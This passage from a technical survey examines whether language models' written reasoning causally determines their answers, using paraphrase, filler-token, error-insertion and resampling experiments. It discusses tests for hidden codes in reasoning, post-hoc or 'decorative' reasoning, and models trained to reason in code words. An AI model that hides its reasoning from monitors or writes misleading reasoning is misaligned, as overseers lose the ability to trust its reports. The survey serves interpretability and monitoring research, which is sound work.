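A more practical approach is to count the consecutive calculations a real model can fit between one written token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count stages of simple operations on at most two numbers, with operations that can happen at the same time sharing a stage. Adding four numbers takes two stages, one to add two pairs and one to add their sums. For Gemma 3 27B, their upper limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂T stages for a text of T tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20 stages, so even a much longer prompt barely raises the limit.

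*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a limit of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model with the early commitment boundaries. These figures are upper bounds on elementary operations. One reasoning step may take very many such operations, so the figures can't be converted into a number of silent reasoning steps. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that a related measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly across open models in recent years.

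It is easier to measure which problems models actually solve without written reasoning. Kurtulush limited three open models to 32 tokens per answer on GSM8K's school word problems and 64 on the harder MATH problems, then compared the results with those from full written reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K, direct answer | GSM8K, with reasoning | MATH, direct answer | MATH, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
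| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | 4.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9% | 93.8% | 31.9% | 87.3% |

When the models answered without written reasoning, their accuracy fell as problems required more consecutive steps. Accuracy stayed roughly level when they wrote out their reasoning. On MMLU and ARC Challenge, written reasoning raised accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points, though the models may have seen some of those questions in training. These three models date from 2024, but newer reasoning models also depend on their written reasoning. When He and colleagues erased it from open reasoning models on MATH-500 and AIME, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

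Results like these help with the problem of compensation. Qwen-2.5-32B could answer about 40% of the GSM8K problems directly, and on those it might keep its answer after any damage to the chain by solving the problem again. On most of the others, if an answer survives the loss of a step, the model is unlikely to have calculated it silently from the question alone. It would have to recover the missing result from the remaining text.

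## Rewording the reasoning or replacing it with filler

Cutting a chain of thought short removes its wording, its content and the extra positions at which the model could compute, so if the answer changes, we can't tell which of these mattered. To separate them, researchers can paraphrase the reasoning, which changes its wording but keeps its content. They can also remove the content and keep the positions by replacing the reasoning with filler, usually a row of dots.

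### Rewording the start of a chain

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether the wording of a chain contains a hidden code, meaning information that a human reader would miss:

1. They took the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on.
2. A language model rewrote this opening in different words. It did not see the question, so it had no reason to steer the text towards a correct answer.
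3. The original model continued from the rewritten opening and then answered.

They avoided rewording complete chains because the last sentences almost always state the answer, which the model could simply copy.

Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy on almost all of the eight tasks. This is weak evidence on ARC Easy, where reasoning hardly affected accuracy in the first place. AQuA, a set of algebra problems, is a better test because reasoning had helped most there. If that gain had come from information encoded in the wording, rewording should have removed much of it.

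Lanham and colleagues also reworded progressively more of the chain, had the model write the rest, and plotted how often it still reached its original answer. If the chain's wording contained a hidden code, rewording only half the chain would destroy the code, so the curve should stay flat or fall. For most tasks the curve rose smoothly, though its early part was flatter for six-sentence chains on AQuA and LogiQA.

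The rise is also evidence that the model used the reworded text. If it had ignored the text, keeping more of the old chain could not have brought the new answer closer to the old one. Some of the rise may come from late sentences that state the answer, although paraphrasing can remove these. In the example Lanham and colleagues print, the reworded version omits the closing sentence that names choice (C).

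### Two explanations for an unchanged answer

If paraphrasing the reasoning doesn't change accuracy, the model's answers may depend on the content of the reasoning rather than its wording, or they may not depend on the reasoning at all. To tell which, an experimenter also has to change the content.

Suppose the experimenter prepares four versions of the addition chain, two in the original wording and two paraphrased. In each pair, the numbers in one version lead to 647, and in the other a mistake in the first line carries through to 747. The table gives invented rates at which three imaginary models answer 647.

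| Model | Original wording, leads to 647 | Reworded, leads to 647 | Original wording, leads to 747 | Reworded, leads to 747 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the content | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Ignores the text | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Relies on a code in the wording | 95% | 60% | 95% | 60% |

An ordinary paraphrase test covers only the first two columns, where the model that uses the content and the model that ignores the text look identical. They differ in the third column.

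The fourth column can expose a fault in the paraphraser. Suppose the four rates were 95%, 95%, 5% and 95%. The paraphraser may have corrected the false sum 204 + 400 = 704, making it look as if rewording stopped the model from using the content. Comparing the numbers in the chain before and after rewording would catch this. A paraphraser that sees the question can more easily make such corrections or add hints. The prompt in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) includes the question along with the chain, whereas Lanham and colleagues withheld the question.

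Four rates of 95% would not prove that the model ignored the text, because it might have read 704, rejected it and worked out the sum again. Early answering can test whether the model can solve the problem without its chain of thought.

Rewording a model's reasoning is similar to measurement noise in Granger tests on the brain, where a faulty electrode distorts the recording without changing the brain. A paraphrase would have the same limited effect if the written reasoning were only a record of a process inside the model, but the model also takes that reasoning as input. Testing whether this input matters often requires changing the content of the reasoning, not just its wording.

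### Combining three tests

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) checked whether a combination of tests could identify models with known faults. They trained versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model, to reason in three abnormal ways. One version replaced numbers and key terms with code words. Another wrote reasoning about an unrelated problem, and a third received the correct answer in the prompt and wrote reasoning for it. Liu and colleagues predicted how the probability of each model's answer would respond to three changes.

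| Reasoning | Remove the chain | Reword it | Substitute unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| In code | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| About an unrelated problem | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Written after seeing the answer | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

They tested the models on three kinds of puzzle, including counting the business days between two dates. Each fault's intended test gave a stronger signal as training went on, although the paraphrase test's signal for coded reasoning later weakened on one puzzle.

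Post-hoc reasoning was easy to detect in the third model, because its prompt still contained the correct answer after Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning chain. It is harder to detect when a model has reached an answer by itself.

Their paraphrase score also needs care. If p is the answer's original probability and q its probability after rewording, the score is

(log q − log p) / −(log q + log p).

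A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores −0.83, while a much larger fall from 0.90 to 0.50 scores only −0.74. The score is therefore a poor measure of effect size when the model starts almost certain. Liu and colleagues mainly used it to compare each trained model with a normal baseline.

### Rewording newer reasoning models

Newer reasoning models write far longer chains than the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. They are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, or by imitating models trained that way. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of nine such models at five points. Their questions included 600 competition mathematics problems that every model had solved. After each edit, the model wrote eight continuations.

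The models usually recovered, even when random characters or a passage of Wikipedia were inserted into their reasoning. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy and shortened the chains, whereas irrelevant or misleading insertions could lengthen them by more than 200%. The models often expressed doubt after an insertion, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", but paraphrasing suppressed these expressions. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover and that the models' reasoning is sensitive to style.

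This is weak evidence of a hidden code. The paraphrases rewrote everything before the chosen point, while the other edits changed or added only one step. The paraphrases could also have altered the content, although the researchers manually compared 100 of them with the originals. In one printed example, the model wonders whether there is a simpler way to set up a problem and writes "Let me see". The paraphrase states that it can use the simpler way, which settles a question the model had left open.

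Losing doubtful phrases may matter only because actual checks disappear with them. *DoubtBench* (2026) tested doubtful wording and checking separately. With a minimal request, doubtful wording raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, but checking alone raised it by 15.0. Adding doubtful wording to checking raised accuracy by only another 0.6 points, which could be chance. Across six models, the added effect of doubtful wording ranged from −1.4 to +2.6 points, with no consistent direction.

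Reworded text may also distract a model because it doesn't resemble the model's own writing. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* avoids this by training a model to write in the reworded style. The researchers took 10,000 correct reasoning chains on mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them, and trained the base model on the results. The trained model did about as well as one trained on the original chains. Paraphrasing the chains in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent, gave slightly worse results.

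The original wording was therefore not necessary for that level of accuracy in mathematics. This is stronger evidence against a hidden code than a test on unfamiliar text, but it doesn't show that the content caused the answers, because a model that ignored its chains would do equally well in either style.

### Dots in place of reasoning

Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole chains of reasoning with dots. For each question, they tried lengths from zero to that of the longest of its 100 chains, in steps of five tokens. No length raised accuracy, and accuracy fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Real reasoning had raised accuracy on AQuA by 15 points, so for that model the gain evidently did not come from extra token positions alone.

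A model has to be able to use the extra positions, and Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that training can teach this. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when you add each digit position separately and keep only the last digit of each sum. The answer is yes for the list 05, 75, 22, 13, because the first digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

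With 12 numbers in the list, the model was always right when it had dots before the answer. Without dots, it was right 66% of the time, close to guessing, despite training for five times as many steps. On another task, counting matching pairs in a disguised list, accuracy was 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler that repeated the input, and 95.1% with written steps.

Dots can help with finding the three numbers because the parts of that task don't depend on one another. One position can add the first and second numbers while another adds the first and third. In the next layer, each position can look for a number that completes its sum. Dots would not help in the same way with a long calculation in which each result depends on the previous one, because they don't increase the number of steps the model can do one after another.

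Pfau and colleagues found this use of dots hard to teach. Models trained only on dots did no better than models without dots. For dots to help, training had to include written solutions that split the problem into independent sums. When the written solutions used each result to decide what to calculate next, as ordinary reasoning does, dots gave no benefit in eight of nine training runs.

### Filler in recent models

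Many recent models benefit from filler without special training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) prevented 13 models from reasoning in writing and placed the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. The prompt contained ten worked examples with the same filler. The table shows accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic with 5–7 operations, no filler | With filler | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | With filler |
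|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but this figure is less reliable because the model's interface doesn't let researchers insert filler into its reply.

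Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains on some tasks. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death, and from 31% to 61% on chains of simple equations. On the equations, it also raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model tested with its written reasoning turned off, from 31% to 46%. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

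The null result from 2023 therefore doesn't apply to language models in general. But Baherwani and colleagues note that filler helps much less than written reasoning on the same problems. They also mention that recent models can benefit from repetitions of the question. Repetition doesn't isolate the effect of extra positions as well as filler does, because it also supplies the content again and lets the model process the start of the question after seeing the end.

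Filler may help by giving the model extra positions in which to work on the question. Brauer and colleagues copied activations from the filler positions of one question into those of another, and in 13% of pairs the model gave the answer that matched the copied activations, so those positions evidently held information about the question. But when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from using any earlier text, filler still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples. The model can't have used those positions to work on the question in that case, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention.

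### When filler disrupts the model

A drop in accuracy is just as ambiguous, because filler is unfamiliar input. Qwen3.5-397B scored about 91% on multiplication without filler, but adding lists of animals or fruits as filler lowered its accuracy to nearly zero. The model produced long outputs instead of short answers. This filler hadn't replaced any reasoning, so the drop can't show that reasoning was necessary.

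The effect of filler depends heavily on which filler is used. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), extra tokens raised accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 points, and smaller models tended to gain more. More than 64 copies of a special padding token severely lowered accuracy in every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Baherwani and colleagues found that using the digits of pi as filler made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples, but better when it had ten.

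An experimenter should try several fillers and compare each with no reasoning. If the model scores higher with real reasoning than with either filler or no reasoning, the text of the reasoning probably matters. If it scores far lower with filler than with no reasoning, the filler has disrupted the model.

Zaman and Srivastava replace a whole chain with a single "..." to avoid problems with repeated dots. This also removes nearly all the extra token positions, so it is closer to deleting the chain. He et al. keep the length fixed by replacing every token in the chain with the same neutral token. They also shuffle the chain's tokens, which keeps its vocabulary but destroys its order.

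Testing filler can also show that the result of a deletion was misleading. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to reason about two problems in turn, with a penalty for discussing the second problem during the first piece of reasoning. The model solved 96.5% of the second problems. Deleting the first piece of reasoning lowered this to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored the original accuracy, so the drop came from leaving that space empty rather than from losing the reasoning's content.

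### Training on irrelevant reasoning

A model can improve after training on written reasoning without using the content of that reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained one such model on 5,000 examples per puzzle, each pairing a question and its correct answer with reasoning about a different kind of puzzle. The model learned to write irrelevant reasoning and could still answer correctly, though Liu and colleagues found it hard to keep accuracy high.

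Reinforcement learning can also leave reasoning with little influence on the answer, even when the text looks relevant. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much the reasoning mattered to the answer before and after such training. Across tasks, gains in accuracy had no significant correlation with gains in the causal importance of the reasoning (0.17). On tasks where the reasoning ended up with low scores for both causal importance and verifiability, models trained without writing any reasoning improved by a similar amount, and their final accuracy differed from that of the models that wrote reasoning by about 5 points on average. When paraphrasing the reasoning doesn't change the answer on tasks like these, it is probably because the model made little use of the text.

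## Inserting errors into single steps

Researchers test whether a particular step matters by changing its content, usually by inserting an error. Paraphrasing, by contrast, keeps the content of the reasoning, and filler removes all of it at once.

Suppose an experimenter changes the first line of the addition chain to 204 + 400 = 704. In an *edit-and-continue* test, the experimenter deletes everything after the altered line and lets the model write the rest. The model might carry on from 704 and answer 747, or go back to 604. In a *forced-answer* test, the experimenter asks for the answer at once, so the model has to use the error, ignore it or correct it without writing any more steps.

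### Letting the model continue

Lanham and colleagues used the edit-and-continue design in 2023. A second model rewrote one sentence of a chain to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The results, scored the same way as early answering, ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA. The original chains were randomly sampled, so regenerating the rest could have changed some answers even without a mistake.

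The multiple-choice format can also hide the effect of an inserted error. In the published example, the correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The error changes 24 to 20, so the model calculates 6%, which isn't among the options. It then picks 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly closer. If it had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded no change in the answer, even though the error had changed the model's calculation.

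Jia and Mu sorted the continuations by what happened to the error. In a *silent bypass*, the model reasons correctly as if the error weren't there. In a *self-correction*, it points out the error and fixes it. In *error propagation*, it follows the error to a wrong answer. They used only questions that the model had first answered correctly. The table shows how often the error propagated, with BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) in the last column.

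| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The kind of error explains little of why Gemma propagated errors more often on some benchmarks than on others. It propagated altered numbers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on the hard arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. The size of the numerical error also made little difference. The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under automatic scoring. The 24% is still higher than the 15% they found on MMLU.

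The distinction between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. A language model classified the recovered chains, and the share it labeled silent bypasses ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how Jia and Mu worded its instructions.

Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, but the edit-and-continue design can't show this. Llama-3.1-8B still reached the right answer after 88% of the edits on GSM8K, yet Kurtulush found that the same model answers only 14% of GSM8K problems correctly without writing out its reasoning. Jia and Mu kept only the 55% of problems that the model had solved, so it could have answered at most about a quarter of those directly. In the remaining cases, the model probably got its answer from the text around the error, including new steps it wrote after the error.

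An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model made no use of the original step, because the model may have corrected for the inserted error, as Hoover's helmsman corrects for disturbances to the ship's course.

### How models recover

Recovery seems to depend on the ability of the model that continues the chain. Von Recum and colleagues counted a model as having recovered if at least five of its eight continuations were correct. With edits 30% of the way through the chain, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered in 65% of cases and QwQ-32B in 99%. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases when it continued the small model's edited chains, while the small model recovered in 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

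Sometimes a model's reasoning carries an error through to its conclusion, but the final answer is still right. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) began the models' thinking text with a passage containing an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6. In one case, the thinking text concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On GSM8K, three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 corrected the error only after the thinking text in 55–78% of cases, and within it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the thinking text in 43% of cases and only after it in another 20%.

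Phan and colleagues attribute these recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. They found the same pattern on new, unpublished problems, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. They also found it when they hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning, so the models are unlikely to have always ignored the reasoning and started again. But the correction may not be hidden, because these models write a final reply after their thinking text and can write the calculation out correctly there.

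The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes in this way. On at most 1.9% of all questions, the thinking text reached a wrong conclusion but the model still answered correctly. That figure overstates the contrast, because most chains contained no mistake to recover from. Among chains that did reach a wrong conclusion, up to 11% still led to a right answer.

The remaining gap is large, but it may partly reflect differences in question difficulty. A model makes its own mistakes mostly on questions it finds hard, while Phan and colleagues inserted errors into reasoning on questions the models could usually solve. A fairer comparison would use a model's occasional mistakes on questions it normally gets right.

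### When foreign text disrupts the model

An edit, like filler, can also change the answer just by confusing the model. Von Recum and colleagues' seven kinds of edit help show how much of a model's reaction comes from the edit being unfamiliar. The table gives the median change in reasoning length across their nine models, excluding the inserted text.

| Edit | Change in length |
|---|---|
| Adding a correct step written by another model | +6% |
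| Adding a wrong step | +16% |
| Inserting random characters into a step | +18% |
| Adding a false mathematical fact | +20% |
| Replacing a step with the start of an unrelated chain | +35% |
| Replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
| Paraphrasing all the reasoning so far | −37% |

The median is a better guide than the mean because one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote over 300% more after every kind of edit, even when the edit was a correct step.

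Inserting irrelevant Wikipedia paragraphs, such as one about slavery and the American constitution in a problem about two-digit numbers, lengthened the models' reasoning far more than inserting a wrong step did. Even a correct step from another model could lead the model to write "Wait" and then confirm that the step was right. The effect of an error is therefore better measured against a correct step from another model than against the unaltered reasoning. By that comparison, a wrong step added about 10 percentage points to the length of the reasoning.

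Some failures happen because the model loses track of the problem. On logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after the start of an unrelated reasoning chain raised the recovery rate by up to 20.5 percentage points, but adding it after a wrong step raised the rate by less than one point.

A stricter test is to predict which wrong answer the edit should produce. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small Qwen3 models lists of facts about invented names, each of the form "the r of X is Y". To answer a question, the model had to follow two to six of these facts in order and write down the name it reached at each step. The researchers then replaced one of those names with another from the list. The list also included facts about the new name, so a model that continued from it would reach a specific wrong answer.

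Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer after 88.2% of 873 edits, and Qwen3-1.7B after 67.6%. A model that the edits had merely disrupted would rarely give the predicted name by chance, so these figures are good evidence that the models used the content of the steps.

The Qwen results differ sharply from Gemma's 3.9% on GSM8K, even though both experiments let the model continue after the inserted error. The Qwen models could also have corrected the error, since the correct facts were still in the prompt. One likely reason they didn't is that a wrong name looks no different from a right one unless the model checks the list again, whereas 204 + 400 = 704 is visibly false. If so, a low rate of error propagation may reflect how easy the error was to spot more than how much the model relied on the step.

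### Measuring the effect of each step

Forced-answer tests prevent the model from writing a repair. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use them to estimate a step's *average treatment effect*, a term from statistics for the average difference that a treatment makes to an outcome. Here the treatment is the original step, as opposed to an altered one, and the outcome is the probability of y\*, the answer the model gives after its complete chain:

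ATE(c) = P(y\* | c, do(original step)) − P(y\* | c, do(altered step)).

The letter c stands for the condition of the earlier steps. The experimenters delete all later steps and add "The final result is" to force an answer. They alter a step by raising or lowering its numbers by 1, 2 or 3, or by deleting the step if it has no numbers.

They measure the effect twice. The first time, they leave the earlier steps intact to test whether this step is necessary given all the earlier ones. A step that repeats an earlier result will have an effect close to zero. The second time, they alter the numbers in all the earlier steps as well, to test whether this step is enough to restore the model's original answer.

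The score is the average size of the two effects, ignoring their signs. For example, altering a step might lower the probability of 647 from 0.98 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.70 to 0.10 when they are damaged. The effects are 0.02 and 0.60, so the step scores 0.31, even though it would seem unimportant from the first test alone.

Most steps scored very low. In the chains that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote for AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps "decorative", and some of these steps look like checks of earlier work.

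That name fits poorly for early steps that choose a method, because forcing an answer can miss their influence, as in early answering. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher. Jia and Mu found the opposite when they let models continue reasoning. Errors a quarter of the way through the chain propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. An early error can affect more of the remaining reasoning, while forcing an answer favours the steps closest to the finished result. Which steps seem influential therefore depends partly on the experiment's design.

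The scale of measurement matters as well. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also corrupt a step, delete the later ones and force an answer, but they work with the scores that a model computes before converting them to probabilities. They take the correct answer's score, subtract the highest score of any other token, and divide by a constant that makes different models comparable. If M is this margin, their measure is

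100 × (M for the clean chain − M for the corrupted chain) / |M for the clean chain|.

Effects that look small as changes in probability can be large on this scale. With two possible answers, a fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 is a change of only 0.009, but it reduces the margin by a third. A step could therefore look decorative when its effect is measured in probability but important when it is measured by the margin.

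| Model | GSM8K | PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

Gemma's negative score means that corrupting the reasoning made it favour the correct answer more strongly. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, but a model whose answer didn't depend on the text would score about zero. Gemma's score shows that the text had a considerable effect in an unexpected direction. This may be because changing statements such as "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus" pushed the model towards "false" on puzzles where "false" was correct.

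Ye and colleagues report that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through a chain and then declines. The peaks in their individual results vary more widely, from step 5 of 8 to the last of 16 steps. They also acknowledge that a low score for a late step can mean the earlier steps were already sufficient.

### Two steps with the same information

A small invented example shows how much this kind of redundancy can mislead. Suppose a chain for 204 + 443 consists of two lines:

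1. 204 + 443 = 647
2. Check: 443 + 204 = 647

A hypothetical model's reasoning has two correct lines. The model answers 647 if at least one correct line is available and 657 otherwise, and it ignores any line with wrong arithmetic. Removing either line leaves the answer at 647 because the other remains. Removing both changes it to 657. Together the two lines completely determine the answer, but the tests divide the credit between them very differently.

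| Test | Effect of first line | Effect of second line |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one line, keep the other and force an answer | 0 | 0 |
| Force an answer just before the line and just after it | 1 | 0 |
| Average the treatment effects with earlier steps intact and altered | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alter the line and let the model continue | 0 | 0 |

When either of two lines is enough to produce the answer, removing one line at a time makes both look useless. Cutting the chain short gives all the credit to whichever line comes first, so swapping the lines would swap their scores.

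Zhao and colleagues' score does better. Nothing comes before the first line, so both of its treatment effects are 1. The second line's effect is 0 when the first line is intact, because the second isn't needed, and 1 when the first is damaged, because the second is enough.

In the last row, the model reads the altered first line but does not use it. It writes the check itself, which restores the answer. If the experimenter alters the second line instead, the model can still get 647 from the first.

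Real chains seem to contain a lot of redundancy. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, changed single steps in mathematical reasoning and left the rest of the chain in place. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it or replaced its activations with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, these changes had no meaningful effect on the answer. They attribute this to the model's ability to recover what it needs from other steps.

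Their main experiment, which removes many steps from the same chain, supports that explanation. They chose problems that the model got wrong at least four times out of five when it had to answer without reasoning, so it probably couldn't solve them silently from the question alone. They removed lines that gave the answer away and kept only as much of the chain as the model needed to answer correctly. Then they kept deleting steps as long as at least four out of five forced answers were right and the model might plausibly have written the remaining text.

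The shortened chain kept 18–31% of the steps on average, depending on the model and the set of problems. Deleting any one of the remaining steps would have broken one of the two conditions, although deleting a single step from a complete chain rarely did any harm. A step can therefore become essential once the steps that could substitute for it are removed.

Deleting steps in random order left cores of similar size, between 22% and 33%. In the two-line example, this kind of procedure would delete whichever line it tried first and keep the other, because the answer would then depend on it. The surviving steps are enough to reach the answer, but other sets of steps might be too, and the model may have used different steps when it had the whole chain.

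Zhao and colleagues also removed steps in groups. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains on MATH preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. If the low-scoring steps had mostly been substitutes for one another, removing them together should have lowered accuracy more, so much of the text was evidently unnecessary for these problems.

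## Resampling a step and everything after it

An inserted error shows how a model handles text that it would probably not have written. To learn what a step does in the model's ordinary reasoning, researchers can let the model write the replacement itself:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer.
2. The experimenter cuts the chain just before one sentence and lets the model continue to an answer many times.
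3. The experimenter cuts the chain just after that sentence and does the same.
4. The difference between the two sets of answers is the estimated effect of the sentence.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) applied this procedure to single tokens to find words where the text could branch towards a different outcome. Later studies mostly resample whole sentences.

Resampling is the closest thing to a randomised trial in experiments on written reasoning, because only sampling noise determines which sentence comes next. It also lets the sentence influence the answer through later text, which forcing an answer does not.

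### From 100 continuations to a score

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) study a model's reasoning about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

Suppose the model is on track to answer 20 when it writes a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal first. The table gives invented results for 100 continuations sampled from just after that sentence and 100 sampled from just before it.

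| Continuations | Number | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Sentence resampled | 100 | 74 | 26 |
| – new sentence has a similar meaning | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| – new sentence has a different meaning | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The first two rows differ by 16 percentage points. That understates the effect of the sentence, because in 60 of the resampled runs the model wrote much the same thing again. Bogdan and colleagues therefore use only the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning. A small language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two sentences count as different if their similarity is below 0.8, the median in the data. The score is

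importance = D_KL[P(A | prefix, different sentence) ‖ P(A | prefix, original sentence)].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If an answer has probability p after a different sentence and q after the original one, it contributes p × log₂(p/q). In the example, the total is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits.

Without the filter, it would be 0.15 bits. The filter preserves the randomisation because it depends only on the new sentence, not on what the model writes afterwards.

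The divergence doesn't show whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely. If the original sentence had led to 19 in only 10% of runs, the score would still have been 0.74. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and add that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. The difference in how often one answer appears, here 40 percentage points, is easier to interpret.

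### Plans and second thoughts

Bogdan and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, on ten competition mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain. The chains averaged 144 sentences, and the model wrote 100 continuations for each sentence.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that went back on an earlier idea, had the most influence, and calculations had less. When the researchers forced an immediate answer instead, calculations moved the answer most. Both results can be right, because forcing an answer tends to miss the influence of a sentence that chooses a method. In the actual chain for the base-16 problem, the chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which turned to the decimal conversion,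 but the forced answers did not show this turning point.

Ten problems is a small sample, although a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern on the same ten. The results of the larger study by Du and colleagues were only partly similar. In correct chains from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, expressions of uncertainty were among the most often influential steps, but calculations were too when the model's long-form "thinking" mode was on. In incorrect chains, the step stating the final answer was the most often influential.

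Bogdan and colleagues also compared resampling with two methods that use the model's internals. One measures how strongly certain parts of the network attend to a sentence, and the other blocks later text from attending to it. Their rank correlations with resampling were 0.22 and 0.20, respectively. The second correlation was positive in 19 of 20 chains and rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the methods measure different things and resampling is noisy. But a correlation of 0.2 means one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, so neither method is a good substitute for resampling.

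They differ partly because resampling measures a total effect. In a chain about page numbers, the model wrote "So, the difference is 187 − 98 = 89", then "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", and then decided to recheck every step. The first sentence raised the chance of the second by 24 points and the chance of the recheck by 17 points. The second sentence raised the chance of the recheck by 32 points. Some of the first sentence's effect on the recheck presumably passes through the second, but resampling can't separate that part from any direct effect.

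### Steps the model would have written anyway

Du and colleagues score a step by its *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning. If a\* is the answer that the original chain reached,

advantage = P(a\* | prefix, original step) − P(a\* | prefix).

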